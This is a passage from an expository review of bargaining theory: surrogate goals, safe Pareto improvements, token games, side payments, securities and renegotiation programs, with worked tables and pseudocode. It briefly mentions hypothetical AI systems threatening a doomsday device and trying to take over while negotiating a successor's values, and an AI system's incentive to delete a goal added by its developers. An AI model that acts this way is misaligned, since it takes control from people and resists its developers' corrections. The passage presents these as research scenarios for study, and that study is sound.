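But the target also loses bargaining power. Baumann estimates how much by assuming that the two sides reach the Nash bargaining solution. Let C be the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, measure how credible the threat is. Without a deal, the target expects to lose αT and the threatener αC. If the target hands over R instead, the product of their gains is (αT − R)(αC + R). The Nash solution makes this as large as possible, which gives R = α(T − C)/2. Every dollar that the surrogate goal takes off the threatener's cost therefore adds α/2 dollars to what the target hands over. The average loss is

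(α/2) × E[(θ_S − θ_O)+],

where E is the average and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. They count as zero because the threatener ignores the surrogate goal when the original threat suits her better.

In Baumann's example, θ_O and θ_S vary independently and follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of θ_O is set to 0 for convenience, and the mean of θ_S is μ, which measures how much more attractive the surrogate threat is on average. The threatener then chooses the surrogate threat with probability Φ(μ/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The loss of bargaining power is proportional to

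E[(θ_S − θ_O)+] = μ Φ(μ/√2) + e^(−μ²/4)/√π.

The table gives both figures for three values of μ. The last two columns show the target's net gain for two values of T when p is 0.2 and α is 0.5.

| μ | Threats deflected | E[(θ_S − θ_O)+] | Net gain if T = 10 | Net gain if T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.20 | 1.22 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 | 1.33 | −0.14 |

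When μ is 0, the two threats are equally attractive on average, but half of all threats are still aimed at the original goal. The target loses some bargaining power even then, because the threatener can choose whichever threat is easier for her. Raising μ from 0 to 1 deflects another 26 per cent of threats and adds 0.64 to the loss measure, while raising it from 1 to 2 deflects only another 16 per cent and adds 0.85.

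Whether the target gains by deflecting more threats depends on how bad the threats are. If T is 10, the best of the three options for the target is μ = 2. If T is 2, that choice leaves it worse off than having no surrogate goal. Baumann concludes that sometimes no surrogate goal may be worth adopting, but that the benefits could still outweigh the drawbacks when T is large. Strictly, his formulas always allow some gain, because a surrogate goal with a very negative μ barely harms the target, although it also deflects almost no threats.

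The trade-off is much milder if the threatener's two payoffs rise and fall together. If their correlation were 0.9 instead of 0, a μ of 0.5 would deflect 87 per cent of threats with a loss measure of 0.53. Both figures are better than those for a μ of 0 with independent payoffs. This supports Baumann's advice to choose a surrogate goal that varies with circumstances as the original one does. Burning $100 and spending it on advertisements cost Alice the same amount, so Bob only has to guess at the other consequences for her, such as lawsuits.

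Alice may also be unsure how the agent will respond. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, gives each goal a vulnerability x, which measures how good a target for threats it is. In one of his examples, threatening a goal is worth 1 − 1/x to the threatener, who therefore gains little from very high vulnerability but does very badly if it is near zero. Suppose Alice knows that the original goal has a vulnerability of 2, and thinks that the surrogate goal's is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The surrogate goal is more vulnerable on average, but threatening it is worth only 0.4 to her in expectation, compared with 0.5 for the original goal, so she threatens the original goal.

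The concession needed to change her mind can be large. Suppose the surrogate goal's vulnerability follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the median vulnerability must be about 1.6 times that of the original goal before she prefers the surrogate threat. If the standard deviation is 2, the median must be about 7.4 times as high. Baumann isn't sure that real threateners have preferences like these. The uncertainty would make the surrogate goal more attractive to a threatener who liked to gamble.

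### Several threateners and several targets

A surrogate goal that is neutral for Alice may not be neutral for everyone else. Suppose Carol owns an advertising agency and can run the same advertisements for $40. If the agent responds only to threats to burn $100, she will threaten to advertise instead, so the agent should treat her threat to burn $40 as it would treat Alice's threat to burn $100. Dan can't find anyone to run his advertisements. The agent should ignore his threat to burn $100, because giving in would give him an effective threat that he didn't have before.

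The agent therefore has to estimate what each threatener could otherwise have done and what it would have cost. Carol has a reason to claim that her advertisements would cost less than $40, and Dan has a reason to claim that he could run some. An agent with a surrogate goal needs to know which default threats were possible, but it doesn't need to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

A different problem arises when a threat affects several people. If somebody threatens to kill the woman in Baumann's example, her relatives may help to pay, but they don't care about her platinum sphere. Even if each of them adopts a surrogate goal, a threatener may prefer a death threat because it puts pressure on the whole family. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a similar problem with three agents, where a default threat against one would involve another but a simple surrogate threat would not.

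If the relatives all adopted the same surrogate goal but their original goals overlapped only partly, someone who cared little about the woman's life might lose money to threats that would otherwise have been aimed mainly at others. Baumann proposes a shared rule that assigns a surrogate goal to every original goal and preserves the distances between them, so that two people's surrogate goals overlap as much as their original goals do. Agents would have to agree on this rule, even though the choice of surrogate goals is arbitrary. They might also be tempted to break it, for example by picking a rarer surrogate goal that fewer people threaten. Baumann doesn't claim to know how to solve either problem.

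### A threatener who wants the harm

A surrogate goal can replace only harm that the threatener would do to extract a concession. Suppose the advertisements would also bring Alice $60 worth of new customers. Their net cost to her would then be only $40, so the matching surrogate threat would be to burn $40. If they brought her $150 worth, she would profit from running them whatever Bob did. Telling him about them would then be a warning rather than a threat, and she would have no reason to burn money instead.

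The same applies to spite. If Alice would pay $30 for the pleasure of seeing Bob's business suffer, advertising costs her a net $70, and Bob can match that with a surrogate threat to burn $70. If the pleasure is worth more than $100 to her, no surrogate threat can replace the advertisements, because she would rather run them than get nothing. If it is worth less, Bob has to guess how spiteful she is. If he guesses too low, the surrogate threat will cost her more than advertising, and she will stick to advertising.

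### An agent that pursues the goal outside threats

An agent that hates money being burned may try to prevent it even when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an agent that wastes resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes to protest against capitalism, and they test language models for this kind of behaviour. Making the agent care less about burning money would reduce the waste, but would also make the surrogate threat less effective. Alice will go back to advertising unless the agent minds her burning $100 as much as it minds losing $400.

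Yudkowsky runs into the same difficulty when he tries to repair his version. To give the AI system less reason to delete the added goal, he considers choosing an event that would have happened anyway at some point in the universe's history. The developers would then have to weight the goal so that the system made only a small effort to prevent the event and didn't neglect everything else.

A dormant goal avoids this conflict, because the agent minds only fires that result from a threat. But the agent must then distinguish threats from offers of trade, which is as hard as it is for an agent that refuses all threats. If it fails to recognise a surrogate threat, Alice will learn that burning money doesn't work. If it mistakes an ordinary offer for a surrogate threat, it may make a concession that nobody could have forced it to make.

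Recognising threats matters even more in an ambitious variant that Baumann describes, in which the surrogate goal is to prevent something the agent's owner would like. Bob's agent could treat a $100 donation by Alice to Bob's favourite charity as a disaster. If the agent refused her demand and she carried out her threat, the charity would get $100. But unless the goal were dormant in the absence of threats, the agent would try to stop other people from donating too. Baumann considers this variant especially brittle.

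If an agent's surrogate goal doesn't affect its behavior outside threats, threateners also have less reason to believe it has that goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that people infer what others value largely from what they do. Alice sees Bob's agent working to protect his sales every day, but she never sees it try to stop anyone from burning money. The agent could occasionally protect banknotes to demonstrate its goal, though this would leave Bob somewhat worse off. Baumann would prefer AI systems whose goals others can inspect directly, which would make such demonstrations unnecessary.

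## Safe Pareto improvements

Bob's surrogate goal reduces the harm from a threat without requiring anyone to predict whether his agent will give in. Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which leave no agent worse off, no matter how the agents would otherwise have bargained.

An ordinary compromise doesn't offer this guarantee. In the 60–40 game, an agent that expected to win 54 on average refused a coin toss worth 50 on average. An SPI doesn't require agents to give up what they expect to win, so it can appeal to two agents that both expect to come out ahead.

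### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the concept with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Geologists find oil in the desert between them, and both countries want to annex the desert. Each chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without. The first number in each cell is Aliceland's payoff.

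| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better by raising an army whatever the other does, so only the top left quarter of the table matters. That quarter is a version of Chicken in which the countries go to war if both demand the desert.

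The two parliaments leave the decision to commissions led by Alice and Bob, because they trust the commissions' judgement more than their own. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do what is best for its country. Neither parliament knows what its commission will decide, and war is possible.

The parliaments can instead agree on new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and they must treat the outcome in which both demand the desert as if it were a war. The parliaments could ensure this by paying the commissions according to the following table.

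| | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, no army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

For the commissions, this is the same game as before under different names. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies. The commissions lose 3 each, but the countries get 1 each, because there is no war. Every other outcome is worth as much to the countries as the one it replaces.

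For example, in the only equilibrium where both commissions play the same strategy, each demands the desert with probability one quarter. War then breaks out in one game out of 16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. Under the new instructions, it is 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities, because the new instructions leave neither country worse off, whatever the commissions do.

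The false payoff for a clash is essential because, as with surrogate goals, whoever sets the demands must still have something to lose from a clash. If the parliaments banned armies but let the commissions pursue their countries' real interests, demanding the desert would always be the better choice, so both would demand it and each country would get 1. If Aliceland thinks Bob will refrain with probability 0.9, it expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 by default, so it would reject the ban. It would accept the new instructions, which are worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

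Each parliament also has to make its instructions conditional on the other's. If Bobbesia gave up its army unconditionally, Aliceland could keep its own and get 5, leaving Bobbesia with −5.

### The definition and its assumptions

Let Π(G) be the outcome that the delegates reach when told to play game G, and let uᵢ be player i's own payoff, which may differ from what its delegate is trying to maximise. A game G′ is an SPI on G if

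uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i, with certainty.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is strict if at least one player has some chance of doing better. The definition compares two outcomes that nobody can predict, so applying it requires assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another, and Oesterheld and Conitzer make two.

The first assumption is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do) and would play the same way if it didn't exist. In the Demand Game, this removes both actions without an army. Removing one player's dominated actions can make some of another player's actions dominated, so the process may take several rounds.

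Game theorists rarely question this assumption for players who meet only once and can't make further commitments, but it is less plausible in other cases. Players who meet repeatedly may well cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though cooperating is dominated in the one-shot game. If the two commissions could sign a disarmament treaty of their own, they might leave their armies at home without any new instructions. The payoffs must also include everything the players care about. If one counts only the money, a responder who rejects 2 units out of 10 in the ultimatum game seems to choose a dominated option.

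The second assumption is that delegates play isomorphic games in the same way once the dominated actions are removed. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the actions and replacing each player's payoff v with mv + b turns one into the other, where m is positive and both m and b can differ between players. Changing payoffs this way doesn't affect which of two gambles a player prefers, so the equilibria stay the same.

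But names can matter, since renaming an option could stop it from being a focal point. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of a game should include such context, so that games with different contexts don't count as isomorphic. This preserves the assumption but makes it harder to apply, because sending an army and sending a head of government will always differ in some way somebody might find relevant.

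The assumption also requires players to ignore how their payoffs compare with each other's. The utilitarian agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments did compare them when they preferred Bach (4 and 1) to Stravinsky (2 each). Multiplying the second player's payoffs by 4 makes an isomorphic game that is at least as good for both players in every cell, so it counts as an SPI. But Bach now gives the players 4 and 4, while Stravinsky gives them 2 and 8, so utilitarian agents would switch to Stravinsky and the first player would get 2 instead of 4. The Demand Game avoids this because the new instructions leave both commissions' payoffs unchanged.

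Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the two assumptions are consistent with each other. They imagine that each delegate has a book with one page for every kind of game without dominated actions, and each page recommends an action. Given a new game, the delegate crosses out the dominated actions, finds the page for the kind of game that remains and follows its recommendation. Delegates who play this way satisfy both assumptions, however good or bad the recommendations are.

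The same reasoning applies whenever someone chooses which game others will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which a friend of Alice and Bob chooses which version of Chicken they will play. The first version has an extra, dominated action. The second removes that action, and the third also replaces each payoff x with 2x + 4. If the friend assumes that neither change affects how Alice and Bob play the remaining actions, the friend can conclude that they will do better in the third version than in the first, without knowing how they would play either. Drawing such conclusions is computationally hard for arbitrary assumptions about how games relate, but easy for natural ones such as these.

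### When delegates can have new goals

To find an SPI of the Demand Game type, the players first remove all dominated actions. They then look for a part of the original game that has the same number of actions for each player as the reduced game, and in which every cell is at least as good for everyone as the matching cell of the reduced game. The delegates play this part of the game with the payoffs of the reduced one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such an SPI exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The search is manageable if few actions survive, because the number of steps grows roughly as mˡ, where m is the total number of actions and l is the number that survive. With 20 actions of which 4 survive, that is about 160,000 steps.

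Sometimes only one player needs to give new instructions. In another of their examples, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. The robots work better on the same project, but the players disagree about which one. They also share a resource that robot 1 can steal and robot 2 can guard. Player 1 gains from stealing whether or not robot 2 guards the resource, so by default robot 1 steals and robot 2 guards, which slows the work.

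Player 1 can forbid its robot from stealing and tell it to value each combination of projects as it would if it were stealing. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. The robots disagree about the projects exactly as before, but whatever they choose, each player gets at least 1 more than it would have otherwise.

If player 1 can make commitments and player 2 can't, player 1 could commit to its favourite project. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that player 2 may resist such a commitment, out of a sense of fairness or to protect its reputation, but that these reasons don't apply to a change that benefits both players.

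When both players have to change their instructions, they can do so in a program game. Each parliament could submit the instruction "play the new game if the other side's instruction is analogous to this one, and otherwise demand the desert with an army". A parliament that submits anything else gets at most 0, because its commission will face an army demanding the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI is a program equilibrium if each player gets at least its minimax value by default. Their result doesn't show that a player would choose the SPI over every other strategy, a problem known as the justification gap.

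The parliaments have many more options if the delegates can play for tokens. They could tell the delegates to play as if the game were real, but to replace a war with some peaceful outcome if they are about to start one. The delegates must still choose as if the war would be real. A strict SPI of this kind exists whenever the delegates might reach an inefficient outcome, and a computer can find one quickly.

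This would also fix the problem with the coin toss in the 60–40 game, which led both players to demand 60 every time. Delegates who treat a clash as worth 0 would demand 60 only as often as before, and their owners would still get 50 on average from each clash.

Even these SPIs can't achieve every improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the delegates might reach (4, 0) or (0, 4), but the players could agree on (3, 3) instead. If the delegates would reach each outcome half the time, each player expects 2 and would gain on average from the agreement. The agreement isn't safe, though, because a player who would have got 4 gets 3. No SPI can give both players an average of 3 in this game, since (4, 0) and (0, 4) are already efficient and an SPI must leave them unchanged.

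### Promises whose breach others can see

A parliament that gives its commission a false payoff has to convince the other side that the commission acts on it. The other side therefore needs insight into how the commission makes decisions, which is even harder to provide when the interested parties make the decisions themselves. For this reason, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that rely only on promises whose breach others can see afterwards. Courts can enforce such promises, and breaking them can damage a person's reputation.

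One such promise is disarmament, which here means giving up certain actions. Suppose Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the text. Bob can limit the damage by insisting on a simple contract, though this makes the contract less useful to both. By default, Alice adds loopholes and Bob insists on simplicity. If Alice promises not to add any loopholes, Bob has no reason to insist. They still face the same conflict over their demands, but each of them gets a payoff exactly 1 higher in every outcome. Anyone can read the contract to check whether Alice kept her promise.

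Disarmament helps only if the remaining actions form a suitable game. Deciding whether a game allows a disarmament SPI is again NP-complete. Even checking a proposed SPI of this kind is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem with no known fast general method.

Token games offer more freedom. The players first promise that what they do in the real game will depend on which token actions they choose. They then choose these actions, which have no effect of their own, for example by writing them on pieces of paper and revealing them at the same time. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, either with its navy or by announcement. Whatever the other country does, each does better by announcing a claim to only the disputed part than by claiming everything,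 so the countries will fight only over the disputed part.

| | Announcement | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Announcement** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If each country expects to get 5, they can't agree on a settlement, because no combination of actions is worth more than 7 in total. But they can agree to play this token game.

| | Token announcement | Token navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Token announcement** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
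| **Token navy** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff v has become 0.6v + 2, so the game is isomorphic to the first. No payoff is lower than before, and most are higher. The countries produce these payoffs with lotteries over outcomes of the real game, including ones they would never have reached on their own. If both claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the country that uses its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1. If a lottery gives one country the better role with probability two thirds, that country gets 5 on average and the other gets 2. The countries can hold the lottery in public, so that each can see whether the other keeps its promise.

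If both countries write "navy", they have to fight a real war with probability one half. The token game would not resemble the original without this wasteful risk. In both games, a country should choose the navy if it thinks the probability that the other will choose the announcement is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. If a clash in the token game were harmless, the countries would choose the navy more often. The Demand Game avoids the waste of a real war by giving the commissions something to fear that doesn't hurt their countries. In a token game, the people who choose also suffer the consequences, so some of the harm has to be real.

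A computer can quickly find token SPIs that use lotteries, but many games don't have any. If two outcomes that the players might reach are both efficient, no SPI can change either one. In the 60–40 game, these outcomes are the splits 60–40 and 40–60. The formula mv + b must then leave a payoff of 60 at 60 and a payoff of 40 at 40, which is possible only if m is 1 and b is 0. All other payoffs therefore stay the same, including the 0 that each player gets from a clash.

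### Burning money, payments and outside bettors

In later work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld make token games more powerful by letting players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other or deal with an outsider.

Destroying value can help because each player's payoffs in an isomorphic game must be a linear function of their original payoffs. In one example, an outcome worth 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2 must become worth 5 to player 1 and stay at 0 for player 2. The players can reach an outcome that gives them 5 each, so player 2 promises to burn its 5. Player 2's payoffs can't rise in this game because one efficient outcome gives it 2, which lies between its best and worst payoffs. A linear function that leaves 2 unchanged and raises the payoffs below it would lower those above it. The same argument implies that if a two-player game has no SPI without burning, burning money can benefit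 only one of the players.

Payments are more useful. In Chicken with Concede, player 2 has an extra action that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding is worse for player 2 than swerving, whatever player 1 does, so the players ignore it by default. But conceding gives a total payoff of 8, while no other outcome gives more than 6. The players can use this extra value to replace each payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5.

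| | Token dare | Token swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Token dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Token swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If the choices are reversed, player 2 still concedes, but player 1 pays it 5. If both write "swerve", player 1 pays 4. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5/12 probability of a real crash and a 7/12 probability that both swerve. Each then gets −2 on average.

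The players can't soften the crash any further if the token game is to treat them alike. A payoff of 5 must not fall, so b must be at least 5 − 5m. The payoffs in each outcome without a crash add up to 6. In the token game this total becomes 6m + 2b, which can't exceed 8. Together, these conditions require m to be at least 0.5, which makes the crash payoff at most −2.

Payments can help even when no actions are dominated. If daring successfully gives player 1 a payoff of 6 but player 2 only 5, player 1's payoffs can change from v to 0.8v + 1.2 while player 2's stay the same. A crash then gives player 1 −6 instead of −9. This works because only one outcome has the highest total payoff. If several outcomes tie for the highest total, it works only if some player gets the same payoff in all of them and that payoff is the player's best or worst. The 60–40 game also fails this test, because its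 two efficient splits both total 100 but each player's amount differs between them.

The last method works in nearly every game. In Symmetric Chicken, the players have the payoffs of Chicken with Concede but can't concede. The payoffs total 6 in every outcome except the crash, so payments between the players don't help. Suppose they each write down a move but promise never to crash. If both write "dare", they both swerve instead, which gives them 3 each, and each then pays 12 to the holder of a security. They end up with −9 each, as if they had crashed. Otherwise they make the moves they wrote, and the security pays nothing.

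The players sell this security before the game and share the price. It pays 24 if both dare and can never cost its holder anything, so anyone who thinks a clash is possible should be willing to buy it. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each dares with probability 1/6, so both dare in one game out of 36 and the security is worth 24/36 = 2/3. Without the security, the players' expected total payoff is 6 − 2/3 = 16/3. Selling it at full value raises their expected total to 6, the highest possible total in this game.

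The same scheme would work in the 60–40 game. The security would pay 100 if both players demand 60, and 20 if both demand 40, which leaves 20 unused. In the equilibrium where they randomise, these outcomes have probabilities of 1/9 and 4/9, so the security is worth 20. Each player's expected payoff would rise from 40 to 50.

The players don't need to agree on how likely a clash is, because they gain from any price above zero. A buyer who puts the chance of a double "dare" at only 1 per cent would still pay up to 0.24. But the buyer can lose money, so the arrangement is an SPI only for the players. It works like insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum in advance and pay out when things go badly.

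It also depends on conditions that may be hard to enforce. The players must not commit to daring before the sale, because doing so would raise the price. The buyer must have no further contact with them, since it profits if they clash. The price must stay secret until the game is over, or the players could infer from it how others expect them to play. Most importantly, the players must be able to pay. Each player in the table promises only twelve units, but two countries that sold such a security would owe its holder the equivalent of what they would have lost in a war.

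If no outsider will bet, two pairs of players in separate games can swap securities. Each pair then receives whatever the other pair would have wasted.

### How often SPIs exist

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in all. They drew each payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game, they checked whether each type of SPI existed and, if so, calculated the most it could raise the players' total payoff. They measured this gain as an unweighted average over all outcomes that remain after removing dominated actions. The averages in the table apparently count games without an SPI as zero.

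| Type of SPI | Games that have one | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| New goals for delegates | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| New goals for delegates, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game, with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

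The first two rows describe cases such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a single outcome is at least as good for both players as any outcome they might otherwise have reached. These SPIs don't rely on the assumption about isomorphic games.

Token games with payments do far better than the other methods, but in 33 per cent of all games they benefit only one player. The other player may have little reason to take part, since it ends up exactly as well off as before. Token games with payments benefit both players in about 13 per cent of games, compared with 8 per cent for token games without payments. Money burning adds even less, because it contributes only SPIs that benefit one player.

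The results also depend on which actions we assume players avoid. An action may be worse than some random mixture of other actions without being worse than any single one of them. If players avoid such actions too, the share of games with an SPI rises by 11 to 54 per cent, depending on the method. For token games with payments, the share rises from 46.3 to 51.6 per cent.

Because every method was tested on the same games, the experiment is good evidence about which commitments are more powerful. Drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution gave a similar ranking. The percentages are much weaker evidence about real conflicts, because random payoffs have none of the structure of a bargaining problem. When two agents divide a fixed sum, every efficient deal has the same total, which is why payments made no difference in the 60–40 game. Random payoffs almost never have exactly equal totals,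 so the experiment hardly ever included such a case.

Most of the methods without payments need a dominated action that players can repurpose, and larger random games have fewer of these, so the percentages also depend on the mix of game sizes. An actual dispute may offer far more options than a random game, such as joint administration of the seaway or a demand without an army, and negotiators can deliberately look for them. The experiment also assumes that players treat isomorphic games alike, so it can't show whether they do.

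### Choosing among several SPIs

Several SPIs may be available, and the agents may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Suppose the Demand Game had another action without an army, which would let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully if both countries chose it. The commissions could treat this outcome as a war, instead of the outcome that the first SPI treats as one. Aliceland would prefer this SPI, but Bobbesia would prefer the first. If each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other accepting its preferred SPI, the instructions don't match, and the commissions play the original game with their armies.

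Players may also be unsure which SPI they prefer. If one SPI mainly improves the outcome in which both sides clash and a second mainly improves the other outcomes, the choice depends on how likely a clash is, an estimate that SPIs were meant to make unnecessary.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the problem is real, but point out that a player can benefit without solving it by agreeing to whatever SPI the other side proposes, provided that no further safe improvement is possible. In bargaining games, nearly every such SPI removes the conflict outcome, which helps both sides. If both players take this approach, they still need a rule for choosing an SPI, and in a symmetric game they might settle on the one that treats them alike. Another partial answer is to guarantee each player the Pareto meet minimum through renegotiation.

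However, an accommodating player may not gain much. The table shows how often the two players in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games had different favourites among the SPIs that could benefit both. For the games where their favourites differed, it also shows how much a player would gain under the other's favourite SPI and under the Nash bargaining solution, as a share of the most it could gain from any SPI.

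| Type of SPI | Games with different favourites | Gain under the other's favourite | Gain under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goals for delegates | 0.2% | 46% | 82% |
| New goals for delegates, with payments | 7.4% | 7% | 54% |
| Token game | 3.2% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game, with payments | 8.3% | 9% | 62% |

Payments make SPIs more common but harder to agree on. They let the players shift gains from one side to the other, which makes token games with payments widely available but also brings back part of the original bargaining problem. Without payments, an SPI usually has to improve both players' positions together, and giving delegates new goals leaves so few options that the players seldom disagree.

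The stakes are lower when players choose between SPIs, since a player who accepts the other's favourite still does no worse than in the original game. But the measurements probably understate how hard it would be to agree, because they assume that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other. In practice, an SPI's worth to a player depends on how that player expects the original game to go, and players may misreport their expectations.

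## Renegotiating after bargaining has failed

The SPIs described so far change the game that agents or their delegates play. Agents can also bargain exactly as they otherwise would, and agree only on what to do if bargaining fails.

### Simulated conflict

DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the idea with two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory. The parties tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of winning the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* calls a similar arrangement simulated conflict. The agents make the same demands as they would without the arrangement, but if the demands clash, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

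In Fearon's dispute over $100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, but fighting is worth $30 to each. The matching lottery is a coin toss for the whole $100, worth $50 to each on average. The lottery changes nothing if the sides reach a deal, but if they don't, it leaves each $20 better off on average than war would.

This works only if both sides keep bargaining as though the war would be real. Otherwise, a side that can get $50 on average from a clash has no reason to settle for $40, as with the coin toss in the 60–40 game.

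The sides also need to agree on the odds. If A thinks it would win the war with probability 0.7 and B thinks its own chance is 0.6, no lottery matches both estimates. A trusted simulation might get round this, since each side could expect to win it, but they would then have to agree on how to build it. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent with important differences. For example, a duel may not reflect the armies' strength, so the stronger army has a reason to refuse it.

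The fallback can itself be a conflict, as long as both sides prefer it to the conflict they would otherwise have. In another of the Center's examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50 per cent share, while B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. They could agree that if their demands clash, each will try to take over without using such a device. Both would keep their original demands and still fight, but less destructively.

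### A program that renegotiates

In a program game, where each player's program can read the other's, players can write into their code the promise to bargain as before. DiGiovanni and colleagues show how this works with their Scheduling Game, in which each player may hold out for its own favourite meeting slot. The full game also has a third slot, which neither player likes much.

| Choices | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
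|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 (player 1's favourite) | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 (player 2's favourite) | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots, so there is no meeting | 0 | 0 |

A renegotiation program has two parts. The default program is whatever the player would have submitted anyway, such as "always slot 1". The renegotiation function maps every outcome to one that is at least as good for both players and, in at least one case, strictly better for at least one of them. For example, it might replace every failure to meet with a meeting in slot 3 and leave all other outcomes unchanged. The program runs as follows.

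```
1  If the other program is also a renegotiation program:
2      work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3      If both renegotiation functions replace that outcome
       with the same outcome:
4          play this player's part of the replacement.
5      Otherwise:
6          play this player's part of the default outcome.
7  Otherwise:
8      run the default against the other program.
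```

Suppose player 1's default is "always slot 1" and its function replaces a failed meeting with slot 3. The table shows the outcome against each of four programs player 2 might submit. The flexible default in the last row is the program discussed earlier that yields only to "always slot 1".

| Player 2's default | Player 2's replacement for no meeting | Line that decides | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
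| Always slot 2 | None (doesn't renegotiate) | 8 | No meeting | 0, 0 |
| Always slot 2 | Slot 2 | 6 | No meeting | 0, 0 |
| Always slot 2 | Slot 3 | 4 | Slot 3 | 1, 1 |
| Flexible | Slot 3 | 4 | Slot 1 | 3, 1 |

In the last row, the defaults already agree on slot 1, so both functions leave the outcome unchanged. Line 2 passes only player 1's default to player 2's default, not the longer program around it. The flexible default therefore receives "always slot 1" as input and chooses slot 1, as it would have if neither player had thought of renegotiating.

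It follows that adding the same renegotiation function to both programs is an SPI. Let a be the outcome that the two original programs would have reached. The new programs work out a in line 2 and replace it with rn(a), where rn is the shared function. By definition,

uᵢ(rn(a)) ≥ uᵢ(a) for each player i.

This holds for every pair of original programs, however stubborn or accommodating. Unlike the SPIs of Oesterheld and Conitzer, this doesn't depend on delegates playing isomorphic games in the same way, because the programs carry out the original bargaining and change only its outcome. If the players choose different functions and these don't agree on a replacement, the players get *a* and are no worse off than before.

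### Why each player would want to renegotiate

An SPI makes both players at least as well off as they would be without it if both adopt it, but each chooses its program alone. A player might refuse to renegotiate because it fears losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that, under four premises, the player should still be willing to renegotiate.

1. Each player chooses the program with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other player's program. These beliefs may be wrong.
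2. The players submit their programs independently, so neither can influence the other's choice.
3. When two programs don't end up renegotiating with each other, each treats the other as it would have treated the other's default. This is the no-punishment assumption.
4. A player that expects the same payoff with or without the renegotiation step includes it.

Suppose player 1 is about to submit an ordinary program and considers adding a renegotiation step, with the original program as the default. If player 2's program doesn't renegotiate, player 1's program runs its default. By the third premise, player 2's program then responds as it would have to the default alone, so the payoffs don't change. If player 2's program renegotiates but specifies a different replacement, both programs run their defaults, and the payoffs again stay the same. If the replacements match, player 1 gets at least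 as much as it would have otherwise. The extra step therefore can't lower player 1's expected payoff, whatever probabilities player 1 assigns to these cases.

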